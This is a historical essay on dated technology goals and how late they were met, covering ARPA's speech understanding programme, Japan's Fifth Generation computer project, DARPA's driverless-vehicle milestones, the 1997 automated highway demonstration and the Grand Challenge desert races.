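People who disagreed about Harpy's importance could still agree on whether it had met the specification, because the limits on vocabulary, errors and computing were numbers that a team could measure in one test. Only the few requirements without numbers, such as "many" speakers and "graceful" interaction, remain open to argument. The five-year limit also made agreement easier, because many of the people who had written the specification were still working on the problem at the deadline.

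Several members of Newell's group, including Reddy, William Woods of BBN and James Forgie of Lincoln Laboratory, were building the systems. They knew what existing programs could do, which helps to explain why they rejected the three-year version. But they were also setting their own test, so they could have chosen one they expected to pass.

The test seems not to have been too easy, since only one of the four systems clearly passed. The specification gave the goal only "a moderate chance of success", and most people who set dated goals leave out even a rough forecast like this. Funding competing systems improved the odds because ARPA needed only one to succeed. If it had funded only BBN or SDC, the goal would have been recorded as a failure.

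### Why ARPA stopped

DARPA listed speech understanding among its terminated programmes in its statement to Congress for the 1978 fiscal year. It reported better than 90 per cent semantic accuracy on 1,000 words, described the research as completed, and said that industry and the armed services could now develop cheap equipment that worked in real time. Officially, the programme ended because it had succeeded, but the agency's priorities had also changed. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, wanted research that a military customer was ready to take over, and critics inside the Defense Department complained that the speech work had no such customer.

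KubeDojo describes a collapse in government funding for speech research that lasted until 1986. But Navy commander Mike Curran, opening the symposium recorded in NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), described "a booming technology area" supported by more than a dozen government agencies. Curran also noticed money moving from basic research to engineering, which would explain why companies could be busy with voice products while universities had no successor to the ARPA programme.

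### What later speech recognition kept

Harpy's search method, beam search, lasted much longer than its grammar. It was the most widely used search technique in the field for decades, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). Dragon contributed the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the observable result of a hidden sequence of states, such as the sounds in a word. Harpy had kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which later researchers restored and estimated from recordings. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system combined this approach with Harpy's search in 1987 and could recognise speakers it had not been trained on.

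DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, when its programme manager Charles Wayne organised research around shared data and tests scored by a neutral government institute. Newell's group had wanted something similar in 1971, although no document shows that Wayne took the idea from them. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credited many abilities of later speech recognisers to statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists. This fits the history of Hearsay-II, whose blackboard design influenced work on other problems, such as protein structure, but not mainstream speech recognition.

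Routine use took much longer than the demonstration. In a 1974 RAND report for ARPA, *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, Turn expected the research to make talking to computers technically and economically feasible "in a few years". In 1976 Reddy predicted that a $20,000 connected-speech system would be possible within ten years. Huang, Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that it took longer, although the eventual price was far lower. If the dictation programs of the late 1990s count as the first such systems, the delay ratio is about 2. Those programs had to handle almost any word a user might say, and their developers needed far more recorded speech and computing power than Harpy's builders had.

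## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

In October 1981, at an international conference in Tokyo, Japanese planners presented a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in speech, pictures and everyday language. The first four generations had run on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then denser chips.

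The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded the project. In 1979 it had asked JIPDEC, a non-profit organisation that promoted computing, to study what kind of computer Japan would need in the 1990s. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo worked out the answer over more than a hundred meetings. In 1982 the ministry and Japanese computer makers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the project, and the companies lent it young engineers.

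*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa, who had presented part of the plan at the 1981 conference. ICOT was to spend three years on basic technologies, four on subsystems and three on a complete prototype.

### Programs as logic

An ordinary program is a list of instructions. In logic programming, a program is a set of axioms, or statements that the computer takes as true, and running the program means proving another statement from them. A very small program might have three axioms:

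- Aiko is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Chika.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

If a user asks for Aiko's grandchild, the computer looks for a proof that Aiko is somebody's grandparent. The third axiom splits the question into two smaller ones, who Aiko's child is and who that person's child is. The other two axioms answer these, giving the name Chika. Each use of an axiom is one logical inference, so this proof takes three. ICOT measured its machines in logical inferences per second. Its first personal machine, which ran from December 1983, performed about 30,000 per second.

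Logic programming was supposed to connect the two halves of the project. Programmers could write down expert knowledge as axioms, and many processors could work on a proof at once, for example by each trying different axioms. ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, did not think logic was a complete account of human thinking. In an interview quoted by Gaines, he said that "at present we have only one solution", something like formal logic, and that more research was necessary.

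### Targets for speed and for applications

ICOT aimed to end the project with a prototype machine that had about a thousand processors and made between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

The committee's preliminary report also set goals for what the computers would do. It divided the work into about twenty-seven projects, most of them with numerical targets and schedules. Gaines summarised them all, including five groups of applications:

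- **Translation:** a system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, which left the other 10 per cent to human translators and cost at most 30 per cent as much as human translation
- **Question answering:** 2,000 words and 1,000 inference rules after five years, and later 5,000 words and 10,000 rules
- **Speech:** a typewriter that took dictation, with a vocabulary that would grow from a few hundred words to 10,000, and a system that could tell several hundred speakers apart
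- **Images:** a store of 100,000 pictures that could analyse a new one in a few seconds and retrieve an old one in a tenth of a second
- **Problem solving:** a Go program that would reach amateur grade 1, the level of a strong club player, and better software for algebra

Some of these are less exact than they look. Gaines's summary, for instance, gives no unit for the 90 per cent translation figure, which could refer to words, sentences or whole documents.

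Gaines thought the project's applications followed from the economics of chips. The industry already made about 25 chips a year for every person in the world, and in the long run only households could buy enough of them. But most people would not buy a computer that took technical skill to use. Keyboards were a particular problem in Japan, because written Japanese needs about 3,500 characters. If Gaines was right about the motive, a fast machine that could not understand speech or language would not have achieved the project's purpose.

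### What the machines achieved

ICOT built five designs of its parallel inference machine (PIM). According to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, the largest could have up to 512 processors, two others up to 256 each, and the remaining two up to 16 each, for a maximum of 1,056 altogether. ICOT's 1992 *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claimed "about 1,000 processors in total". The original goal was a prototype with a thousand processors, and the largest machine had about half that.

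The project did better on its speed goal. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), an evaluation by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher, and Howard Shrobe, reports a measured speed of 150 million logical inferences per second, 5,000 times that of ICOT's first personal machine. This was within the planned range, near the bottom.

*What is PIM?*, also published by ICOT, gives a higher figure of about 250 million reductions a second for the full 512-processor machine. In ICOT's later programming language, a reduction is the equivalent of an inference. A single processor managed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second on a simple program that joins two lists, and 512 processors at 490,000 each would reach about 250 million. The higher figure therefore looks like a calculation that assumes every processor is always busy, so the measured 150 million is the better one to use.

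Both numbers are also for favourable conditions. ICOT reported that its real applications ran dozens to hundreds of times faster on the parallel machine than on one processor. An application that ran 100 times faster would have made at most about 60 million inferences a second, below the planned range. However, the plan did not specify a benchmark, so counting this as a miss would be unfair.

ICOT finished close to its original deadline of March 1992. MITI added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements, so the delay ratio for the speed goal is between 1 and 1.1. Furukawa expected in 1993 that a machine the size of a large cabinet could reach the top of the target range, 1 billion inferences a second, by about 2000, which would give a ratio of about 1.8.

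### What happened to translation, speech and images

By 1992 ICOT had applied its machines to legal reasoning, genetic data, chip design, theorem proving and automatic program writing. It had also built a large database system. Its work on language included DUALS, an experimental program for understanding Japanese text. But ICOT's overview of its achievements includes no translator, dictation machine or system for analysing pictures, and it lists language processing among the technology's future applications.

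Other Japanese groups continued to work on translation. The government had a separate national project for translating scientific abstracts, and many companies developed their own systems. *JTEC Panel on Machine Translation in Japan* (Carbonell, Rich and colleagues, 1992), a review of this work for the American government, described translation as a technology that Japan expected to become important to its place in the world economy.

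| Application | Final target | ICOT's result by 1992 | Date reached elsewhere, and delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100,000 words, 90% accuracy, 30% of human cost | No system | 2021 at the latest, if phone interpreters count: at most 3.9 |
| Dictation | 10,000 words | No system | Late 1990s: about 1.6 |
| Images | 100,000 pictures, retrieval in 0.1 seconds | No system | No clear date |
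| Question answering | 5,000 words, 10,000 rules | Research programs | Cannot be scored |
| Go | Amateur grade 1 | Missed | 2016 at the latest: at most 3.4 |

The Go date is when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who was far stronger than amateur grade 1, so the true ratio must be lower. The dictation date is for programs in English.

Gaines had thought that the speech and question-answering targets were "not very demanding". He cited ARPA's speech programme, whose objectives he described as "comfortably achieved", and a Japanese system that recognised 93 per cent of speech from ten people with a vocabulary of nearly 2,000 words. But Harpy was the only system that had clearly passed ARPA's test, and its grammar allowed only a fixed set of sentences. A speech typewriter has to accept whatever its user wants to say. Gaines treated a demonstration under narrow conditions as evidence that a much broader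 system was near.

### How the goals changed

The project's early supporters had promised practical benefits as well as a fast prototype. In its summary in JIPDEC (1982), the committee expected fifth-generation computers to be "in wide use" in the 1990s. It predicted that they would raise productivity in farming, fishing and public services, save energy and help the country care for its old people. It also predicted that their intelligence would "approach that of a human being".

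ICOT planned each stage in detail only when the one before it was ending, and MITI set the budget according to what the researchers had achieved. This is a reasonable way to run research, because nobody in 1981 could have known which designs would work, but it also let goals be dropped without anyone announcing that they had failed. By 1992 ICOT described its aim as "new computer technology for knowledge information processing", a phrase vague enough to cover nearly any result. Kazunori Ueda, who designed the language at the centre of the project, described the technical goal in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) as parallel inference technology, with logic programming as its "working hypothesis".

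There is a case for judging the project by the narrower version of its goals. The speed target was in the plan from the start, so ICOT did not choose it to suit its results. Gaines considered the applications "probably best regarded as test cases" that would push the underlying technology to its limits. He also noticed by the mid-1980s that ICOT was working upwards from the hardware, although the plan had been presented as starting from the needs of users. But ICOT never ran the most demanding of these tests. By the original wording, it met its speed goal but missed its goals for translation, speech and images.

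### Why the machines did not become products

ICOT's machines were fast partly because they had special circuits and instructions for logic programs, but that kind of advantage doesn't last long. Furukawa calculated that the speed of ICOT's processors on ordinary, non-parallel logic programs had quadrupled every three years. If general-purpose chips improve at that rate, a special machine that starts four times faster loses its lead in three years unless its makers redesign it. Companies that sold ordinary processors by the million could afford constant redesigns, but ICOT built only a few machines. Workstations from Sun and personal computers with Intel chips soon overtook specialised hardware of this kind.

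According to Furukawa, anyone who wanted to run ICOT's large programs needed one of its inference machines. ICOT's programming language also had a version for ordinary Unix computers, but it was too slow and limited for large programs and was mainly useful for learning the language. MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project, starting in 1993, to move the software to standard machines.

The programming language had also changed. Prolog runs one step at a time, and when it reaches a dead end it goes back and tries another axiom. This is hard on a parallel machine, because a thousand processors would have to keep track of one another's abandoned attempts. ICOT researchers studied newer languages that avoided the problem, including one that the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro had devised while visiting the institute in 1982. Ueda then designed a simpler one, which became the core of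 KL1, the project's main language.

These languages use "committed choice". Suppose a program has two rules for getting from Kyoto to Tokyo, one through Nagoya and one through Kanazawa, and the line beyond Nagoya is closed. Prolog would try Nagoya, fail, go back and find the route through Kanazawa. A committed-choice program checks a short condition attached to each rule, picks one rule whose condition holds and permanently discards the rest. If it picks Nagoya, it fails even though the route through Kanazawa is open.

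Committed choice made parallel programs practical, and ICOT wrote a whole operating system in KL1. But the computer no longer searched for every possible proof, which had been much of the attraction of logic programming. Programmers who needed a full search had to write it themselves or use separate software such as ICOT's theorem prover. KL1 was therefore further from the original idea that people would state what they knew and leave the reasoning to the machine.

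Feigenbaum and Shrobe thought KL1 was an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines, but they reported that ICOT's applications were only demonstrations, which nobody deployed. Computer makers lost enthusiasm because the project had not produced a stream of applications that their customers found effective, and because it depended on a language outside the mainstream.

### What the evaluators thought

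ICOT invited foreign researchers to assess the project in June 1992. The German logician Wolfgang Bibel gave one of the most favourable assessments in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He thought that ICOT had demonstrated logic as "a uniform and efficient framework" for designing machines and software together, and praised the "enormous gains" from parallel processing.

Shapiro was more divided. In 1983 he had written that the project aimed to develop integrated systems for the major applications of the next decade and to raise Japan's standing in the world. In *Report* (Shapiro 1992), he considered both goals "fully achieved". But he acknowledged that supporters had also hoped to prove the superiority of logic programming beyond doubt and to have commercial applications well under way, and that neither had happened. ICOT's applications showed the practicality of the approach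 "but not its conclusive superiority". ICOT had little time to write them and developed them in "an artificial setup" instead of with people who needed them. Shapiro warned that the software would die without further support from the institute.

Evan Tick, an American who had worked at ICOT for a year, summarised the opinions of other foreign researchers in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). He reported that most of them admired the abstract vision and thought the project had failed mainly because its machines could not compete commercially.

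In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundström argued that ICOT could not produce both the best possible science and the best possible products, because MITI had set it up with a ten-year term and a staff mostly on temporary loan from industry. They still thought the project's technical goals looked achievable by 1992.

Most of these evaluators had reasons to judge the project favorably. Bibel and Feigenbaum had been invited speakers at the 1981 conference, Tick had come to ICOT on a grant for visiting researchers, and Shapiro's language had influenced KL1. Their criticisms, which agree with one another, are therefore more convincing than their praise. None of them disputed that the machines worked, but several doubted that anyone outside the institute would use them.

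The French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions had made one of the sharpest criticisms more than ten years earlier, at the 1981 conference. He supported most of the plan but said the planners did not seem to have consulted users enough.

### What the project cost

Published totals for the project range from about $320 million to more than $416 million, and most of the difference comes from the exchange rate. Furukawa's figures are:

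| Stage | Fiscal years | Cost (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | 22 |
| Final | 1989–1991 | 21 |
| Extra year | 1992 | 3.6 |
| Total | 1982–1992 | About 54 |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the project's cost at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. The conversion uses 130 yen to the dollar, which is about right for the early 1990s. But ICOT spent the money over eleven years, and the yen was much weaker at the start. When Creative Computing (1984) reported on the project, 5.1 billion yen was worth about $22 million, or some 230 yen to the dollar. At that rate the whole project would have cost about $235 million.

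Another common total, a little under 57 billion yen or about $320 million, covers the years up to 1994. The extra 3 billion yen or so probably paid for the follow-on project, and the dollar figure implies an exchange rate of about 178 yen to the dollar, between the early and late rates. The most useful figure is therefore 54 billion yen for the eleven years of the main project, which covers the ministry's spending but not the companies' own. This was not an enormous sum for the industry, as IBM's research budget for 1982 alone was about 370 billion yen, nearly seven times as much.

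### The reaction abroad

Gaines described the announcement as a shock to "a drowsy West". Japanese companies had overtaken Western ones in cars and memory chips, and now Japan's government had built a national plan around AI, which many Western funders had given up on in the 1970s.

Many people abroad read the plan as a forecast. JIPDEC's summary set a requirement for the designers, that computers "should be given in one form or another" the abilities to learn, associate and infer. The American magazine Creative Computing was more definite: "These will be computers that can learn, associate, make inferences, make decisions". Gaines even expected the technology early, with the fifth generation complete and widely available at low cost by 1988, and AI in routine use between 1988 and 1995. The Japanese planners had encouraged such readings by mixing their requirements with predictions of wide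 use in the 1990s.

Other governments and companies responded with similar programmes. A British delegation attended the 1981 conference to explore working with Japan, and concluded that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach. This led to the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and funded research on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people use computers. The European Community started ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology. American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a shared research laboratory, and DARPA began Strategic Computing, whose goals included a driverless vehicle.

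Foreign observers believed the plan largely because of Japan's success in cars and chips. But in those industries Japanese companies had mostly caught up with existing products, so they could see what they were trying to match. Furukawa wrote that MITI had chosen the Fifth Generation to stop catching up and take on the risks of leading. Japan's earlier record was therefore the wrong comparison. A better one would have been earlier attempts to build machines that understood language, most of which had run late.

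## American goals for driverless vehicles, 1983 to 1997

Alarm about Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA win support for a large computing programme. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the agency's plan, proposed machines that would see, understand speech, plan and reason. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and had spent about $1 billion when the programme ended in 1993.

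DARPA chose three military projects to "pull" the research along: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The fullest account of the vehicle is in *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history with the same title as the plan. DARPA commissioned the book and then stopped funding it. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had no terrain to cross or obstacles to avoid. But the navy already had secret research of that kind, so Kahn reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the army, a much harder problem.

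### How DARPA set the milestones

Clinton Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, wanted milestones that would put pressure on the researchers. He and a colleague asked experts in computer vision what schedule was reasonable, and Kelly thought their answers were far too cautious. He recalled that he took their numbers and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and they compromised with Kelly on a schedule that he still considered too easy and they considered too hard.

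The most detailed list of milestones is by Leighty and Lane (1985), in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, a paper by two army researchers. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984. Its results were:

| Year | Goal | What the vehicle did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km on a paved road at up to 10 km/h, no obstacles | Drove a road course at up to 10 km/h, with a sharp bend and a turn back | Met |
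| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding small fixed objects | 4 km at 10 km/h | Missed, but nearly met in 1987 |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route it planned itself, identifying soil and ground cover | Several km across country at 3.5 to 5 km/h | Mostly met |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | No attempt | Abandoned |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h, changing its route when blocked | No attempt | Abandoned |
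| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of paved and unpaved road at up to 50 km/h | No attempt | Abandoned |

Sources disagree about the final goal, the road speed for 1990. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, an appendix to a study of unmanned army vehicles, gives it as 80 km/h, but the main text of DARPA's plan describes a vehicle that travels at up to 60 km/h.

### What happened at the demonstrations

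DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one on the schedule, perhaps to have something to show during budget hearings in Congress. According to *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985), Martin Marietta's vehicle had to travel 1 km at 5 km/h, using the camera to navigate for more than 75 per cent of the distance.

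The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds and used its camera for 870 metres, or 86 per cent of the distance. It easily met the vision requirement. Leighty and Lane recorded its speed as 5 km/h, but the average was only 3.5 km/h. The run was still a large advance, because a few years earlier a robot cart at Stanford had needed about ten minutes to move one metre.

In November 1985 the vehicle completed a harder course without a stored map to fall back on when its vision failed, although it often behaved erratically. By June 1986 it could follow a road more reliably, but it did not yet have software for avoiding obstacles. Engineers added this in time for the demonstration of November 1987, when the vehicle reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. If this counts as reaching the 1986 goal, the delay ratio is (1987 − 1983) ÷ (1986 − 1983)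 = 1.3.

The cross-country runs began in August 1987. Software from the aerospace company Hughes chose a route from a digital map and adjusted it as the vehicle's laser scanner detected gullies, bushes and rocks. According to the National Academies, this was the first time a robotic vehicle had driven across open country using its own sensors. The vehicle completed about three-quarters of its runs over the following year. The engineers had picked routes without obstacles less than about 60 to 90 centimetres high, which it could not detect. The runs came close to the 1987 goal, but they were demonstrations under favourable conditions.

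### Why finding the road was difficult

The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, about three metres high, with a camera at the front and racks of computers inside. In its simplest form, it followed a road like this:

1. The camera took a colour picture, and an image processor stored the amount of red, green and blue light at each point.
2. The software used these colours to decide which points were road and traced the road's edges.
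3. It calculated a line of points down the middle of the road.
4. A second program compared this line with earlier ones, rejected it if it looked implausible, and otherwise planned a path along it.
5. A third program steered along the path, using a compass and a count of wheel turns to work out the vehicle's position.

The second step caused most of the trouble. For example, if tarmac looked bluish at noon and the dirt beside it looked reddish, the engineers might tell the software that bluish points were road. But a shadow could make the dirt look bluish too, and the software would then classify the shaded dirt as road. The engineers had to adjust the rule by hand for different roads and conditions.

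The vehicle's performance changed from month to month and even from one test to the next. The software mistook dirt left on the tarmac by heavy vehicles for the edge of the road. Low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road surface also confused it, as did fresh asphalt patches. Time's *Over Hill, over Dale* reported that the vehicle mixed up shadows and logs and got confused at intersections.

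The University of Maryland, which supplied much of the vision software, tried four methods for working out the road's shape. The first sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. The second was fast but worked only on flat ground, and the third worked on hills but not on curves. The fourth handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, working on a smaller robot, had similar problems. Their software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and they had to mark the edges of a park path with masking tape.

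Faster computers would have helped with some of this. The vehicle needed 1.75 seconds to process each picture, so at 10 km/h it travelled nearly five metres between pictures. At 80 km/h it would have travelled 39 metres, about twice the range of its laser scanner. It also could not process camera and laser data at the same time.

In 1983 DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. It wanted the hardware to take up no more than about 0.4 cubic metres and use less than a kilowatt. By 1989 the computers on driverless vehicles could perform about 100 million instructions per second, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the estimate.

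### Why DARPA ended the project

The plan assumed that research would supply the vehicle with new technology, but the contracts for the vehicle came first. Martin Marietta started work in August 1984, whereas DARPA signed most of its vision research contracts in 1985 and three in 1986. For the early demonstrations, the company had to rely mainly on parts it could buy.

The demonstrations also left little time for other work. The vehicle made more than 400 test runs in the two months before the June 1986 event. Kelly invited reporters to watch, and a public failure would have hurt the whole programme, so the engineers preferred narrow methods that would work at the event. One company's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, and nobody could test it in a car park. University researchers were supposed to try out their ideas on the vehicle but had trouble getting access.

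On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers visited the test site near Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, few of whom wanted to use it. The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and DARPA had already spent more than $13 million on the project. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

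The army showed little interest because it had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. The navy, by contrast, helped design the battle management system for its Pacific Fleet headquarters, and its officers tested each version on live data in a room near the operations centre. Roland and Shiman judged this system the most successful of the programme's original applications.

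Roland and Shiman concluded that the vehicle had held back new technology instead of advancing it. Good evidence supports this for the early years. But by 1987 Martin Marietta was using software and a parallel computer from Carnegie Mellon, and the vehicle was improving quickly. DARPA gave up the milestones just as the arrangement was starting to work, so it is hard to know whether the vehicle would have met the goals for 1988 to 1990.

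### How other vehicles did on the later goals

Other teams soon reached the speeds in the plan. By 1989, a vehicle from the Bundeswehr University in Munich had reached 100 km/h on a German motorway. It tracked only a few features, such as the road's edges, and did not detect obstacles. Shadows and puddles could cause errors.

In 1985 Carnegie Mellon proposed a van, later named Navlab, on which researchers could run risky experiments away from the publicity around Martin Marietta's vehicle. Navlab moved at ten centimetres per second in its early tests. In 1991 a Carnegie Mellon system drove at more than 80 km/h using a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network received camera pictures while a person drove and learned which features should lead to which steering movements, so engineers no longer had to write a rule for each kind of road. Strategic Computing's planners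 had largely ignored neural networks. A later Carnegie Mellon car used a notebook computer, which showed that following a good road at speed needed far less computing than DARPA had expected.

The delay ratio for the 1990 goal depends on which parts of the goal count. For speed alone, the ratio is 1.1 based on Carnegie Mellon's vehicle and at most (1989 − 1983) ÷ (1990 − 1983) = 0.9 based on the Munich vehicle. The full goal also included woodland, unpaved roads and planning a route. In DARPA's next series of army demonstrations, which ended in 1998, vehicles reached only about 24 km/h on dirt roads, so the ratio for the full goal is more than (1998 − 1983) ÷ (1990 − 1983) = 2.1.

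The programme's speech goals turned out better. DARPA had planned for systems to recognise 100 words spoken by a known person in 1986 and 10,000 words spoken by anyone in 1992. Roland and Shiman reported that the programme met its numerical goals for speech recognition, partly because chips and computers had improved. Researchers could test speech systems in the laboratory on recorded sentences, without preparing a public event each year.

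### The automated highway of 1997

Congress set a much simpler goal in the *Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991*, which funded American roads and public transport. It asked the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, with a fully automated road or test track in operation by 1997. The aim was to fit more traffic onto existing motorways. The department worked with a consortium that included General Motors, the University of California at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

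The consortium's demonstration, Demo '97, took place from 7 to 10 August 1997 on a 7.6-mile (12 km) stretch of Interstate 15 near San Diego. The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997), a press release from the consortium, reported that more than 500 elected officials and other guests attended the opening. Laser Focus World's *Cars drive themselves at automated highway demo* reported seven kinds of automation, including a self-driving bus and a lorry.

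The best-known display was a line, or platoon, of eight Buick LeSabres. Each had two computers in the boot that controlled its steering, accelerator and brakes. Roads & Bridges' *Nation's first automated highway system demonstrated in San Diego* reported that workers had set magnets into the car-pool lanes one metre apart. Sensors on the cars measured the magnets' fields, which are strongest directly above each magnet. If a car drifted left, the field grew stronger on its right side, and the computers steered right until the car was centred again.

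The cars kept their distance with radar. According to ScienceBlog (1997), which published a Berkeley news release, they travelled exactly 21 feet (6.4 metres) apart. The computers sped a car up when the gap grew and slowed it down when the gap shrank. The leading car also sent the others information about what was ahead. This matters in a long line because, if each driver reacts only to the car in front, light braking by the first car can become a hard stop further back.

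At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 6.4 metres in about a quarter of a second, which is much too short for a human driver to react. Drivers are often taught to leave a gap of three seconds, or about 80 metres at that speed. If each Buick was five metres long, the platoon of eight took up about 85 metres, roughly the same as one car with a three-second gap in front of it.

The magnets avoided the problem that had troubled Martin Marietta's vehicle. Shadows, mud and low sun do not change a magnetic field, so the cars did not need to recognise the road. But they could drive themselves this way only on roads with magnets installed.

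Cameras had also improved by then. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reports that a person had to take over for only about 72 miles of Carnegie Mellon's 1995 coast-to-coast drive, mostly on a newly paved road in Kansas that had no lane markings yet.

### Why the highway programme closed

The demonstration took place on time and the cars worked. But by 1998 the Department of Transportation had ended its support for the consortium and turned to driver aids, such as collision warnings, which could reach ordinary cars sooner.

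Meeting the deadline left problems that a better demonstration could not have solved. Drivers would not pay for an automated car until there were roads for it, and states had little reason to convert lanes until many people owned such cars. Someone would also have had to keep other traffic out of the automated lanes and accept responsibility for crashes.

The goal was also easy to meet because Congress had allowed either a road or a test track. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, the Federal Highway Administration described the event as a "proof-of-technical-feasibility demonstration" that the act required. The agency wanted it to show that automated highways were "a viable and practical option", but the four-day event tested only whether the technology worked.

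Under the act's literal wording, the delay ratio is (1997 − 1991) ÷ (1997 − 1991) = 1. If the goal was an automated highway for ordinary traffic, nobody had reached it by the end of 2026, and the ratio is more than 35 ÷ 6 = 5.8. Scoring by the literal wording is fairer, since Congress chose it, but gives almost no information about when such a highway might open.

### Yearly milestones compared with a single event

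DARPA's yearly milestones were more informative than the highway programme's single result. By the end of 1987, observers could see that DARPA's vehicle was about a year late in driving on roads, roughly on time in open country, and still far from the speeds planned for 1990. The highway programme's result came after six years, and the organisers had chosen the road, the cars and the manoeuvres.

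Teams could also tailor milestones to their vehicles. Martin Marietta picked routes that suited its sensors, just as the highway consortium installed magnets that suited its cars. But DARPA's later milestones switched between roads and open country and added tasks such as using landmarks and finding another route when blocked, so a method that worked in only one place would eventually have failed. The drawback was that the engineers spent much of their time preparing for the next event.

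The highway consortium could concentrate on one date because its system had to work for only four days in San Diego, with no later test to prepare for. When DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with its desert races, it also used single events, but the teams could not choose the course.

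## DARPA's prize challenges and the 2015 target for unmanned combat vehicles

When DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2003, it offered a cash prize instead of a contract. One of its reasons was a goal Congress had set three years earlier, that a third of certain ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The races produced a working desert vehicle within two years, but the Army fell far short of the goal.

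### The goal Congress set in 2000

*HR 5408*, which contains the text of the U.S. defence act for the 2001 fiscal year, set the armed forces a goal of using "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" in a third of their deep-strike aircraft by 2010 and a third of their "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. It also reserved $100 million for joint programmes between DARPA and the armed services. The Secretary of Defense had until the end of January 2001 to report how the Army would change its buying plans to meet the goal, so Congress set the date before anyone had a plan for meeting it.

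Under the act, a vehicle counted as unmanned if it was autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, as long as soldiers could recover it and use it again. A tank that a soldier drove by radio from another vehicle would have qualified. But "operational ground combat vehicles" meant only those that the Army bought through its Future Combat System, a planned family of new vehicles and robots connected by a network, so the tanks and troop carriers it already owned did not count.

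Later descriptions usually left this limit out. DARPA's *Congressional Mandate*, written for sponsors of the first race, quoted a Senate version in which the one-third goal applied to the ground combat vehicles "of the Armed Forces". The magazine *National Defense* later described the goal as a third of the Army's vehicles by the end of the decade, getting both the vehicles and the date wrong.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

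The first Grand Challenge offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles (229 km) of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA's rules banned any human control during the race, although Congress would have accepted remote control for its 2015 target.

Fifteen vehicles started the race on 13 March 2004, and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, went about seven miles, or 5 per cent of the route, before it took a hairpin bend too fast. One vehicle hit a fence, another reversed when it reached some sagebrush, and several did not move at all. DARPA awarded no prize, and the next day it announced a second race.

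For the second race, DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and received 195 applications, up from 106. According to DARPA's (2006) report to Congress on its prizes, agency staff watched videos, visited 118 teams, and tested 43 vehicles at a California racetrack before choosing 23 finalists. DARPA closed the race area for more than two months beforehand so that nobody could practise there, and revealed the 132-mile (212 km) route only two hours before each vehicle's start.

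Five vehicles finished the course, which had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees and ended with a steep mountain pass beside a sheer drop:

| Team | Average speed (mph) | Approximate time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| Gray Team (Louisiana) | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| TerraMax (Oshkosh) | 10.2 | 12.9 |

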